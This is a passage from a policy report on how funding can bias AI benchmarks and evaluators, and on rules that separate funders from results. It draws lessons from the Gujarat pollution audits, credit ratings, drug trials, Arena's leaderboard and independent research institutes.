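Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the system that the experiment covered, a private firm visited the factory in three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Factories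 reported paying about 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
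- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old system, where auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

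Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at factories under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others, or between 0.11 and 0.14 lower if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose.

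The researchers changed several parts of the audit system together, so the experiment can't show what central payment would achieve alone. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported at the reformed factories jumped when the bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also argue that each part depends on the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will win business even when the fee comes from a central pool. The Gujarat experiment therefore offers little support for a compulsory AI testing fund that collects fees centrally but lets developers choose their evaluators.

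The closest match in AI is an audit of one company's safety practices, where an evaluator can overlook a problem without anyone else seeing the evidence. Inventing a benchmark score is harder if software grades the answers and the evaluator keeps records of every run. The repeat measurements are still worth copying. Repeating 20% of the runs would add $200,000 to the cheapest version of the worked budget and $3 million to the most expensive.

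The Gujarat reform provides no evidence about how to choose the right test, because the state had already set which pollutants to measure and their limits. An AI evaluator usually decides for itself what to measure and what limits to set, and repeating its tests can't show that it chose the wrong things to measure.

### Credit ratings that the issuer pays for

The term issuer-pays comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that, before the switch, Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose mainly for bonds with higher expected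 fees or weaker credit.

That comparison comes closer than Gujarat to isolating the effect of who pays, although nobody assigned the payment method at random. Duflo and colleagues summarise two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades.

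A rating requires a judgement about the future, which leaves much more room for generosity than a multiple-choice test with a correct answer key. But even when scoring is automatic, evaluators decide whether a crash was the model's fault, how much time an agent gets, and whether a developer's complaint justifies another run. In the AI institutes' first joint test, changing how answers were extracted moved one model's score by several points. An evaluator could settle each doubtful case in favour of a valued customer without entering a false number.

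Strobl and Xia's result suggests that if an evaluator sells private tests to the developers it ranks, readers should look most closely at the scores of its largest customers.

### What sponsored drug trials have in common

Drug research offers better evidence on how a sponsor can influence the choice and design of a test. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. The results are risk ratios, which are the share of company-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of the other studies with that outcome.

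| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not graded in the summary |

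A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independently sponsored studies favoured a product, about 64% of the company-sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too imprecise to support a conclusion. The agreement figure means that company-sponsored papers more often drew conclusions that their own results did not support.

The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on random assignment, follow-up and the reporting of planned outcomes, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane therefore attributes the favourable results to biases that the standard checks miss.

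Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several possible ways for a sponsor to influence results, including how it frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data, selects results and words the conclusions. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, which could mislead doctors even if the trial measured the outcome perfectly.

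Companies may be better at picking promising products to test, which could explain part of the gap without any bias. The review compares existing studies and can't completely rule this out. It is also dated, because its searches ended in 2015, and the journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues relies on the same searches.

The exact ratios don't transfer to AI, because a drug trial usually tests whether one product works, while a benchmark ranks many. However, the finding about quality checks is the most useful for an automatically scored benchmark. A reviewer can confirm that the answer key is right, the code works and every model faced the same items without learning whether a sponsor steered the benchmark towards tasks that suit its own model.

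Such steering is easier when benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. If nobody has settled what "reasoning" means, a funder that prefers mathematics puzzles can define it in practice by paying for tests made of them.

### Private attempts on Arena's leaderboard

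The most detailed AI evidence concerns Arena, the website that ranks models by visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of Arena's head-to-head comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper shows how large developers could gain an advantage without buying anything. It can't show what Arena's paying customers received, because Arena didn't start selling evaluations until later in 2025.

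Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

Testing many versions helps because every score contains some luck. If a developer tests N equally good versions and publishes only the highest score, it can expect

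> published score = true score + c × standard error

where c is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. That margin implies a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

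The paper's simulation produces much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in.

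Fresh votes do remove luck, as the operators say, but the versions a developer tests usually differ, and the best one may win because Arena's visitors prefer it. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, although even those margins of error overlap. LMArena considers it good if private tests help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on how closely the visitors resemble the people who will use the model, and on whether rivals get as many attempts.

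The usefulness of a benchmark result also depends on whether the developer releases the version it tested. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

The software developer Simon Willison argued that Arena gives companies a strong incentive to game the system if they can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. Readers could also have used the hidden scores to judge how reliably each company makes good models. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply skipped the issue of selective publication, which he found the most interesting.

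Arena's operators deny favouring anyone. They say their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had room for. LMArena's revised policy of September 2025 makes that permission explicit. Arena also marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Developers still receive the results of their anonymous tests privately. Giving every developer the same permission also helps large companies more than universities, which rarely have 27 versions of a model to submit.

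A benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring has the same weakness, and an inflated score stands until the next round because no new votes arrive to correct it. In the earlier example of 500 tasks, luck gives a single-run score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of ten identical versions would score about two points too high. Running each task five times would cut that excess to less than one point.

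### Who saw Arena's questions

Developers also learned what Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models appeared in enough comparisons to receive 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer that ran its model on its own computers could collect every question sent to it, but a developer whose model ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving its models.

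LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% by its own count and that the paper had left many of them out. The two counts are closer if the paper's 8.9% for fully open-source models is added to its open-weight share, which makes 38.6%. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the leading developers more data to help them stay ahead.

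The data are useful because visitors repeat questions. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained a small model three times, each time with a different share of Arena data.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
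| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. LMArena correctly objects that the result doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge. The paper does cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, however. The experiment is good evidence that training on similar questions can raise a score without making a model better in general. It doesn't establish that OpenAI or Google trained on Arena's data in this way.

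A developer that sees a yearly benchmark's items early, as OpenAI could with most of FrontierMath, can use them to decide what to train on next. Even knowing the mix of topics would be enough, for example that a third of the test concerns spreadsheets.

Retiring models can also change a ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. This had happened to about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one while the mix of questions was changing reordered the others. An evaluator that drops old tasks or models to save money can therefore alter a ranking by accident, which is a good reason to decide on retirements before seeing the new scores.

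Many of the paper's authors disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. They also acknowledged that some of the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large developers. Their counts of private versions are more persuasive than their estimates of how many points those versions gained, because the leaderboard's operators defended private testing but disputed the size of its effect.

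### Subjects that few developers test

A funder can also influence what the public knows by leaving a subject out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel and colleagues, compared 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations from outside sources. It found that the developers covered social effects such as bias less thoroughly than the outside evaluators did.

The researchers also interviewed developers, who said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or satisfied a rule. Under those conditions, a company has no bad results to suppress because it never pays for the tests that would produce them.

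The study doesn't trace who funded each evaluation, so it can't prove that funding caused the gaps. Outside researchers may know more about bias, and developers may consider it someone else's job. But the interviews make it plausible that commercial priorities contributed. If sponsors chose the subjects of a public benchmark, social effects would probably be among the first they dropped.

### Foundations

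There is much less evidence on philanthropic funders. The Cochrane review compares company money with all other sponsorship, so it can't show whether foundations bias the studies they pay for. In Gujarat, research grants helped support the reformed system, but the researchers studied only the factories' influence, not the donors'.

Donors can also have a stake in the results. A foundation that exists to reduce catastrophic risks can make a better case for its work with an alarming result than with a reassuring one. It may sincerely believe that the alarming tests are the important ones, as Coefficient Giving's call for proposals implied. Because a few donors support many evaluators, one foundation's priorities can also shape several supposedly separate projects. The existing evidence shows which subjects funders choose and how concentrated the money is, but showing an effect on results would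 require comparing tests of the same ability by evaluators with different donors.

### Governments and their own statistics

Governments have a longer record of influencing results, because they pay for economic figures that voters use to judge them. In 2007 Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected online supermarket prices in five Latin American countries from October 2007 to March 2011. His estimates roughly matched official inflation in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but were nearly three times the official rate in Argentina.

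Like Argentina, the other four countries paid for their own statistics, but their figures held up. Public money alone therefore doesn't produce false numbers, though it can give a government the means to produce them if the statistics office has too little protection.

Statisticians can also come under pressure after they publish. Andreas Georgiou, who took charge of Greece's statistics office in 2010, revised the country's 2009 budget deficit upwards. The European Union's statistics office accepted his figures, but in 2017 a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty for releasing them without his board's approval. President Trump acted faster when he dismissed Erika McEntarfer after a weak jobs report, but the next director could take a similar warning from it.

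A government would gain less from a good benchmark result than from a low inflation rate, since few voters follow AI scores. It would have more at stake if the ranking placed a leading domestic company below a foreign rival or embarrassed a ministry that had just bought a low-ranked model. It might not need to alter any scores, because it could delay publication or pay for more tasks in a field where domestic companies do well. The American testing centre's silence shows that delay is possible, though there is no proof that results were suppressed.

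Cavallo could check Argentina's inflation figures because supermarket prices were public. Outsiders can't rerun a benchmark whose items are secret, so a government that controlled both the items and the publication of scores would be harder to catch manipulating the results.

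## Rules that separate funders from results

A separation rule prevents funders from influencing a benchmark's content, scoring or publication of results. Funding can affect a round at many points, from the choice of subjects to the renewal of a grant, and each rule covers only some of them.

| Rule | Influence it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of all money and in-kind support | Hidden sponsorship | Staff time, and donors who want to stay anonymous |
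| Cap on any one funder's share | Threats to stop paying | Lost income |
| Payment before results | Punishment for a bad score in the current round | Less hold over a careless evaluator |
| Published test plan | Extra attempts, changed weights, dropped tasks | Less freedom to fix mistakes |
| Guaranteed right to publish | Delay, softening and suppression | Some developers refuse early access |
| Recusal and limits on shareholdings | Personal gain from a score | Fewer experts to choose from |
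| Sole custody of held-out items | Early sight of the questions | Security, and the public's ability to check |
| Outside audit of the scoring | Generous treatment of doubtful answers | Reviewers' fees |

### Disclosure, caps and advance payment

Disclosure lets readers consider who paid when they judge a score. It has to include free use of models, valued at what a customer would pay. Otherwise, the accounts would omit $3 million if access to the four expensive models in the mixed version of the worked budget were free. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that gave it tokens, but readers also need the value of each gift to tell a small favour from a subsidy.

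Disclosing a funder is easy, but it leaves readers to correct for a bias they can't measure. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Grading AI models is a different task, but an evaluator that has disclosed its sponsor may also feel freer to grade generously.

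A cap limits how much a programme can lose when one funder leaves. If no funder may supply more than a share c of the income, then

> largest payment = c ÷ (1 − c) × what everyone else pays

With a 20% cap, a funder can give at most a quarter of what all the others give together. Epoch AI's other large donors have given about $2.2 million since 2022, so under this cap Coefficient Giving could have given only about $550,000 instead of $47.8 million. A programme could set a low cap for the companies it tests and give other funders several years to fall below their own cap. It should also count connected funders as one. For example, Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, so the three are not fully separate funders.

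If a funder pays before the results are known, it can't punish a bad score until the next round. Developers that offer free model access should likewise provide it as prepaid credits they can't cancel. Paying early gives the funder less control over quality, so an independent trustee may have to hold the money and release it as the evaluator completes the work.

### What Meta's trust secured

Meta funded its Oversight Board in advance through a $130 million irrevocable trust. The trustees pay a separate company that employs the board's staff, so Meta can't stop anyone's salary after a ruling it dislikes. The board has overruled Meta in most of the cases it has decided, which shows it is willing to disagree. The figure doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong, because the board picks its own cases.

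The original money was always going to run out. Meta added $150 million in 2022, but in 2024 the board still announced staff cuts.

Meta also kept control of the board's powers. It chose the first four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. It must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can ignore recommendations on policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily. Similarly, a developer that funded a benchmark through a trust could make every payment and still withhold its newest model from testing.

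### A published plan and the right to publish

A test plan, written before anyone sees a result, fixes the subjects, the number of attempts, the scoring and the publication date. *PREP-Eval v1.0* gives a step-by-step protocol for writing one, drawing on ideas from psychology and software testing. Evaluators can depart from their plan if they record and justify the change, which makes selective reporting easier to spot.

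Someone still has to compare the results with the plan. A team led by the physician Ben Goldacre checked 67 clinical trials published in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. A benchmark could ask an outside reviewer to make the same comparison before publication.

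Developers can also use a detailed plan to work out what to train for. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, discusses this problem and describes an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer. The evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random, so the developer has to work on everything. This can work better than a fully open rule if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

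Drawing the weights at random would be a bad way to decide a public ranking. In the earlier example of two models, A wins if coding counts for 70% of the total and B wins if translation does, so the winner would depend on the draw. Publishing a separate score for each subject avoids this problem and gives funders less reason to argue over the weights.

The right to publish stops a funder from suppressing a result after testing. Some arrangements deliberately omit this right. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which developers could have their models tested and then choose whether to share the results with the US government's AI institute. This may encourage developers to look for faults, but on a public leaderboard the same terms would remove many of the lowest scores.

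A customer's contract can also restrict publication. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering tests of Oracle's database software in the 1980s, Oracle barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. A programme that tests AI models through ordinary accounts should check for similar terms before paying for the runs.

The evaluator also needs to keep its evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an assessment could become less independent if the developer controls the assessor's notes or records. An evaluator that runs its own tests on released models can keep every answer on its own computers, which puts it in a stronger position than one working inside a company, provided it can pay for a lawyer if the developer threatens to sue.

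### What AEF-1 covers and leaves out

A recusal rule bars people with a personal interest in a developer from decisions that affect it. Combined with limits on shareholdings, it prevents an evaluator's staff from profiting directly from a score. ARC Prize already has one for its staff and board. Such rules are a burden in a small field, because many of the people who can write a difficult test of AI agents have worked for a developer.

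Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce, released *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* calls it a standard and checklist. It covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and Dave and colleagues single out access to models, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal.

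Access belongs on that list because a poorly informed evaluator can mislead readers even if nobody has paid it to. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited what outside evaluators may learn about a model and demanded results on very short deadlines. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic" without a uniform set of rules. A shared minimum standard could help a small evaluator refuse bad terms, since it could expect competitors to refuse them too.

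AEF-1 has support among evaluators. METR's staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The Forum, which now has twelve members, planned to release a new standard at its public launch in San Diego. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists speakers at the launch from METR, RAND, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. But an evaluator that supports the checklist may not meet it in every contract, so a funder should ask to see the completed checklist for its own project.

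The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised both the standard and the Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several gaps:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns part of it, but AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it.
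- The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- An evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back.

He illustrates them with an invented founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up an evaluator. Their father's money supports both organisations. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

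The example is extreme, but most of the gaps matter in practice. For instance, some of the field's few large donors have invested in AI developers. A programme can close this gap by asking its large donors to declare their holdings. It can also require staff to report job offers, and keep anyone who has left a developer away from that developer's results for a year. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, also objects that the same people appear at several of the Forum's member organisations. This overlap makes the evaluators less independent of one another, though it doesn't by itself tie them to a developer.

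The AI Evaluator Forum's later letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter on ownership. It says that leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they embed, and that evaluators should have full editorial control and refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Such rules cannot remove evaluators' fear of losing future access, though those who benchmark models already on sale have less reason for it.

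### Who holds the secret questions

Only the evaluator should hold the held-out items, so that funders and developers cannot see them. This rule would have kept OpenAI from seeing most of the FrontierMath problems it paid for. Testing a closed model still exposes the questions to its developer, unless the developer hands over the model. MINT Lab notes that the thirty people who wrote an August 2026 report knew of no developer that had ever given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of a leading model to keep a benchmark secret.

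*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection from developers as much as developers need it from evaluators. Until better technology is available, a contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them, but the evaluator can't easily check that the developer complies. Scale AI blocks models that may have been exposed to its secret questions. A yearly programme can't simply do the same, because it deliberately reuses some questions to link one round to the next. It could instead compare each developer's scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty.

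When a benchmark is secret, readers have to trust the evaluator because they can't check whether a question is fair or an answer is right. If the evaluator depends on one funder, readers also have to trust that funder not to interfere. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions and answers, while making its design public. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

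The SAT, the American college admission test, already works roughly this way. Its owner, the College Board, keeps live questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST also keeps the data for its face recognition tests secret and publishes the protocols and results. Stanford makes nearly everything about its HELM benchmark public, so anyone can check it, but developers can also train on its questions. Scale AI keeps its leaderboard questions private and explains its general method. The company also sells training data to developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble its test tasks, which would give its customers an advantage on the leaderboards.

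Open procedures let outsiders challenge a bad definition or a missing subject without seeing the questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on a Canadian government website, similarly advises evaluators to document their methods and uncertainty but withhold details that would undermine the test.

Truong and colleagues also keep the rules for matching answers and combining scores private, because developers can tune a model to a known formula. This is risky for a benchmark with several funders, because a hidden formula would let an evaluator adjust the weights after seeing which model won. The evaluator should publish the formula, or at least commit to it before testing.

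Evaluators can make such a commitment with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. Before the round, the evaluator publishes a fingerprint of each item, its answer key and any hidden scoring rule, adding random text before computing it so that nobody can find the contents by guessing. When it retires an item, it releases the file and the random text so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint. A match proves that the evaluator didn't change the item after seeing the scores, but not that the item was fair or that nobody leaked it, so a few outside experts still need to inspect the live items under confidentiality rules.

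### Outside audits and the Health Effects Institute

An auditor can check the scoring by regrading a sample of stored answers instead of repeating every run. Regrading 2,000 answers, 100 from each of 20 models, would cost $16,000 at six minutes an answer and $80 an hour. If the original grader was wrong 2% of the time, the auditor could estimate the overall error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. For any one model, the margin would be nearly three points, too wide to detect mild favouritism. The auditor should therefore draw a larger sample from the models of any developer that helps pay for the benchmark. The evaluator shouldn't choose the auditor alone, because it would then have the same kind of influence over the auditor that a funder can have over the evaluator.

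The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, has used outside review for much longer. It studies the health effects of air pollution and receives about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from vehicle makers. A stricter pollution limit can cost vehicle makers a lot of money, while the EPA has to defend the limit in court, so each side would notice if the institute began to favour the other.

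The institute's Research Committee chooses and oversees studies. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in that work, assesses the finished report and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with it. Sponsors don't control whether the institute publishes results, even when the results are unwelcome.

Its best-known test came after two large American studies in the 1990s linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA relied on the studies for a new limit in 1997, and industry groups demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. The institute arranged for a separate team to reanalyse both sets of data in private. The first study had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the new team put the difference at 28%. The second study's results also held up. The institute published these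 findings in 2000, although half of its core funding came from companies that would have preferred a weaker link.

One well-known case can't prove that the institute's sponsors never influence it. The sponsors contribute to its research plans, so they can affect the choice of subjects, and either side could stop paying. The arrangement also depends on the funders having opposing interests. Rival AI developers share too many interests to check one another, so governments or buyers should provide about half of a benchmark's funding.

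A benchmark could copy the two committees at little cost. One group would choose the items, and another would review the scoring and publish its comments beside the results. Eight reviewers working ten days each at $800 a day would cost $64,000. Because the reviewers would have access to the secret items, their scrutiny could also substitute for the public scrutiny that secrecy prevents.

### A developer that pays 40% scores badly

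Suppose a benchmark costs $10 million a year, and one developer supplies $4 million, including $1.5 million in free model use. The developer's new model solves 310 of the 500 tasks (62%), and a rival's solves 320 (64%). The developer complains that 30 of the tasks its model failed are flawed and asks the evaluator to drop them and delay publication.

If the evaluator agrees, the developer's score rises to 310 out of 470, or 66%. The rival solved 20 of the disputed tasks, so its score falls to 300 out of 470, or 63.8%. The developer's model now leads, although it hasn't solved any more tasks. This can happen without anyone lying, because some of the complaints may be justified.

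Under the test plan, only a wrong answer key or a technical fault can disqualify a task, and the evaluator must then remove it for every model. Outside auditors examine all 30 challenged tasks and find that six are flawed. The rival had solved four of those, but it stays ahead with 316 of the remaining 494 tasks (64.0%), compared with 310 (62.8%) for the developer. Ideally, the auditors would also check some tasks that the developer hasn't challenged, because a company has no reason to report a flaw that helps its own model.

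Sole custody of the items kept the developer from seeing them before the round, although its computers have now received them all. The plan prevents it from submitting more versions of the model to get a better score. Recusal keeps an employee who owns shares in the company out of the dispute. But the rest of the staff know that the developer supplies 40% of the budget, and recusing individuals can't remove an interest they all share.

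The round can finish because the developer paid in advance and can't cancel its credits. The evaluator has a guaranteed right to publish, so it can release the scores on the planned date, with a note about the six discarded tasks. It discloses the $4 million beside the ranking. Most readers will probably believe this result, since it went against the largest funder. They may be more doubtful next year if the same developer is still paying and its model comes first.

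The developer may instead decide not to renew, and none of the eight rules can make a voluntary funder pay for another round. The next round would then start with $6 million, and only a cap could have limited the loss. With a 20% cap and the same $6 million from everyone else, the developer could have paid no more than $1.5 million. The programme would have had to run on $7.5 million from the start and test fewer models or tasks, but the developer's departure would have cut its income by a fifth instead of two-fifths.

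## Keeping the programme going and adding countries

No rule can make a voluntary funder renew, so a programme's survival depends on the money it has secured beyond the current round. For a programme that costs $8 million a year, the main options are:

| Arrangement | Money needed | What it secures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants | $8 million each year | The next round | One late or refused renewal can cancel it |
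| Three-year pledges | Promises of $24 million | Three rounds | All the pledges may end together |
| Reserve of one round | $8 million on top of normal income | About a year to replace lost funders | The programme can spend it only once |
| Ten-year fund | About $65 million | Ten rounds | Rising costs can empty it early |
| Endowment | $200 million | Every round, if costs rise no faster than prices | Few donors can give that much |

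A programme on yearly grants can lose its funding between rounds, as CASP did when its federal grant ended. Longer pledges help most if they end at different times. If three equal funders sign three-year pledges in the same month, the whole $8 million comes up for renewal at once, but only about $2.7 million comes up at a time if they sign a year apart.

### How long a reserve lasts

At the end of 2024, MLCommons had net assets of $4.55 million, equal to 6.7 months of that year's $8.17 million spending, according to ProPublica. A year earlier, its net assets had equalled about 20 months of spending. The ratio fell mainly because spending nearly tripled, while net assets fell by only 7%. A growing programme should therefore set its reserve target in months of spending and add to the reserve before it expands.

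Few programmes lose all their income at once. If MLCommons had lost half its 2024 revenue and kept spending at the same rate, it would have been short by about $4.3 million a year, and its net assets would have covered the gap for almost 13 months. Cutting costs would have made the money last longer, though it would have run out sooner if some of the assets were hard to turn into cash.

An endowment is money that the programme invests and never spends, using the returns to pay for its work. If the endowment can pay out 4% a year, the programme needs $200 million to cover $8 million a year. That is about four times what Epoch AI's listed donors have given it since 2022. MLCommons earned $273,000 from investments in 2024, about 3% of its spending.

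The 4% has to be what remains after costs rise:

> Endowment = yearly cost ÷ (investment return − yearly growth in cost)

With a 6% return, an endowment would need $200 million to fund the programme permanently if costs grow 2% a year, and $800 million if they grow 5%. If costs grow as fast as the investments, no endowment lasts forever. The price of testing record-holding models has lately risen at least threefold a year, so an endowment is a poor way to pay for runs. It is better suited to staff and security, which would need $30 million at $1.2 million a year. The programme would then keep its secret items and the people who understand them even in a year with no money for a full round.

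A fund that the programme gradually spends is cheaper than a permanent endowment. At a 4% return after inflation, $65 million provides $8 million a year for ten years. A donor might reasonably prefer this because AI testing changes so quickly.

### Comparing this year's score with last year's

Suppose model A led last year's ranking with 70% on 500 tasks. The evaluator then replaces half the tasks with harder ones, and this year's leader, model B, scores 68%. Model B is clearly better, because it scores 82% on the 250 tasks that appeared in both rounds, while model A scored 70% on them. Its overall score is lower only because it solved 54% of the new tasks, so comparing the overall scores would wrongly suggest that AI had got slightly worse.

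These shared tasks link the two rounds, though imprecisely. If the models get different results on about a quarter of the 250 tasks, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points. Errors build up when the evaluator compares distant rounds through a chain of such links. Over nine links, the typical error grows to about 9 points, because the combined error from independent links grows with the square root of their number. Keeping a small group of tasks for many years shortens the chain but gives those tasks more chances to leak.

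The other way to link rounds is to run last year's models on this year's tasks. This has become harder because developers withdraw models quickly, and last year's winner may no longer be available. *When the Model Retires (2026)* cites trackers that put a commercial model's life at 6 to 12 months, compared with 18 to 24 months previously. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3 models, including later versions such as 3.5, between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice.

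To keep results comparable across years, the evaluator can give current models some of next year's tasks without counting the results. When those tasks enter the ranking, it will already have scores from models that may no longer be available. However, this sends the tasks to the developers' computers a year early. Including a few downloadable models in every round would also help, because the evaluator can keep copies and run them indefinitely.

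Old scores are a useful record, but they can't show how a retired model would do on harder tasks. The multilingual leaderboard *M-GATE* (2026) keeps every model's score permanently, even after the developer withdraws the model. Each score stays tied to the version of the test that produced it and is comparable only with other scores from that version.

An evaluator can also run an old test and its replacement side by side. ARC Prize did this in its 2026 contest, which offered $2 million in prizes and had separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and the newer ARC-AGI-3. Entrants' software had to work without internet access, so ARC Prize couldn't use the contest to link the scores of commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra on the two tests.

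### What a skipped year destroys

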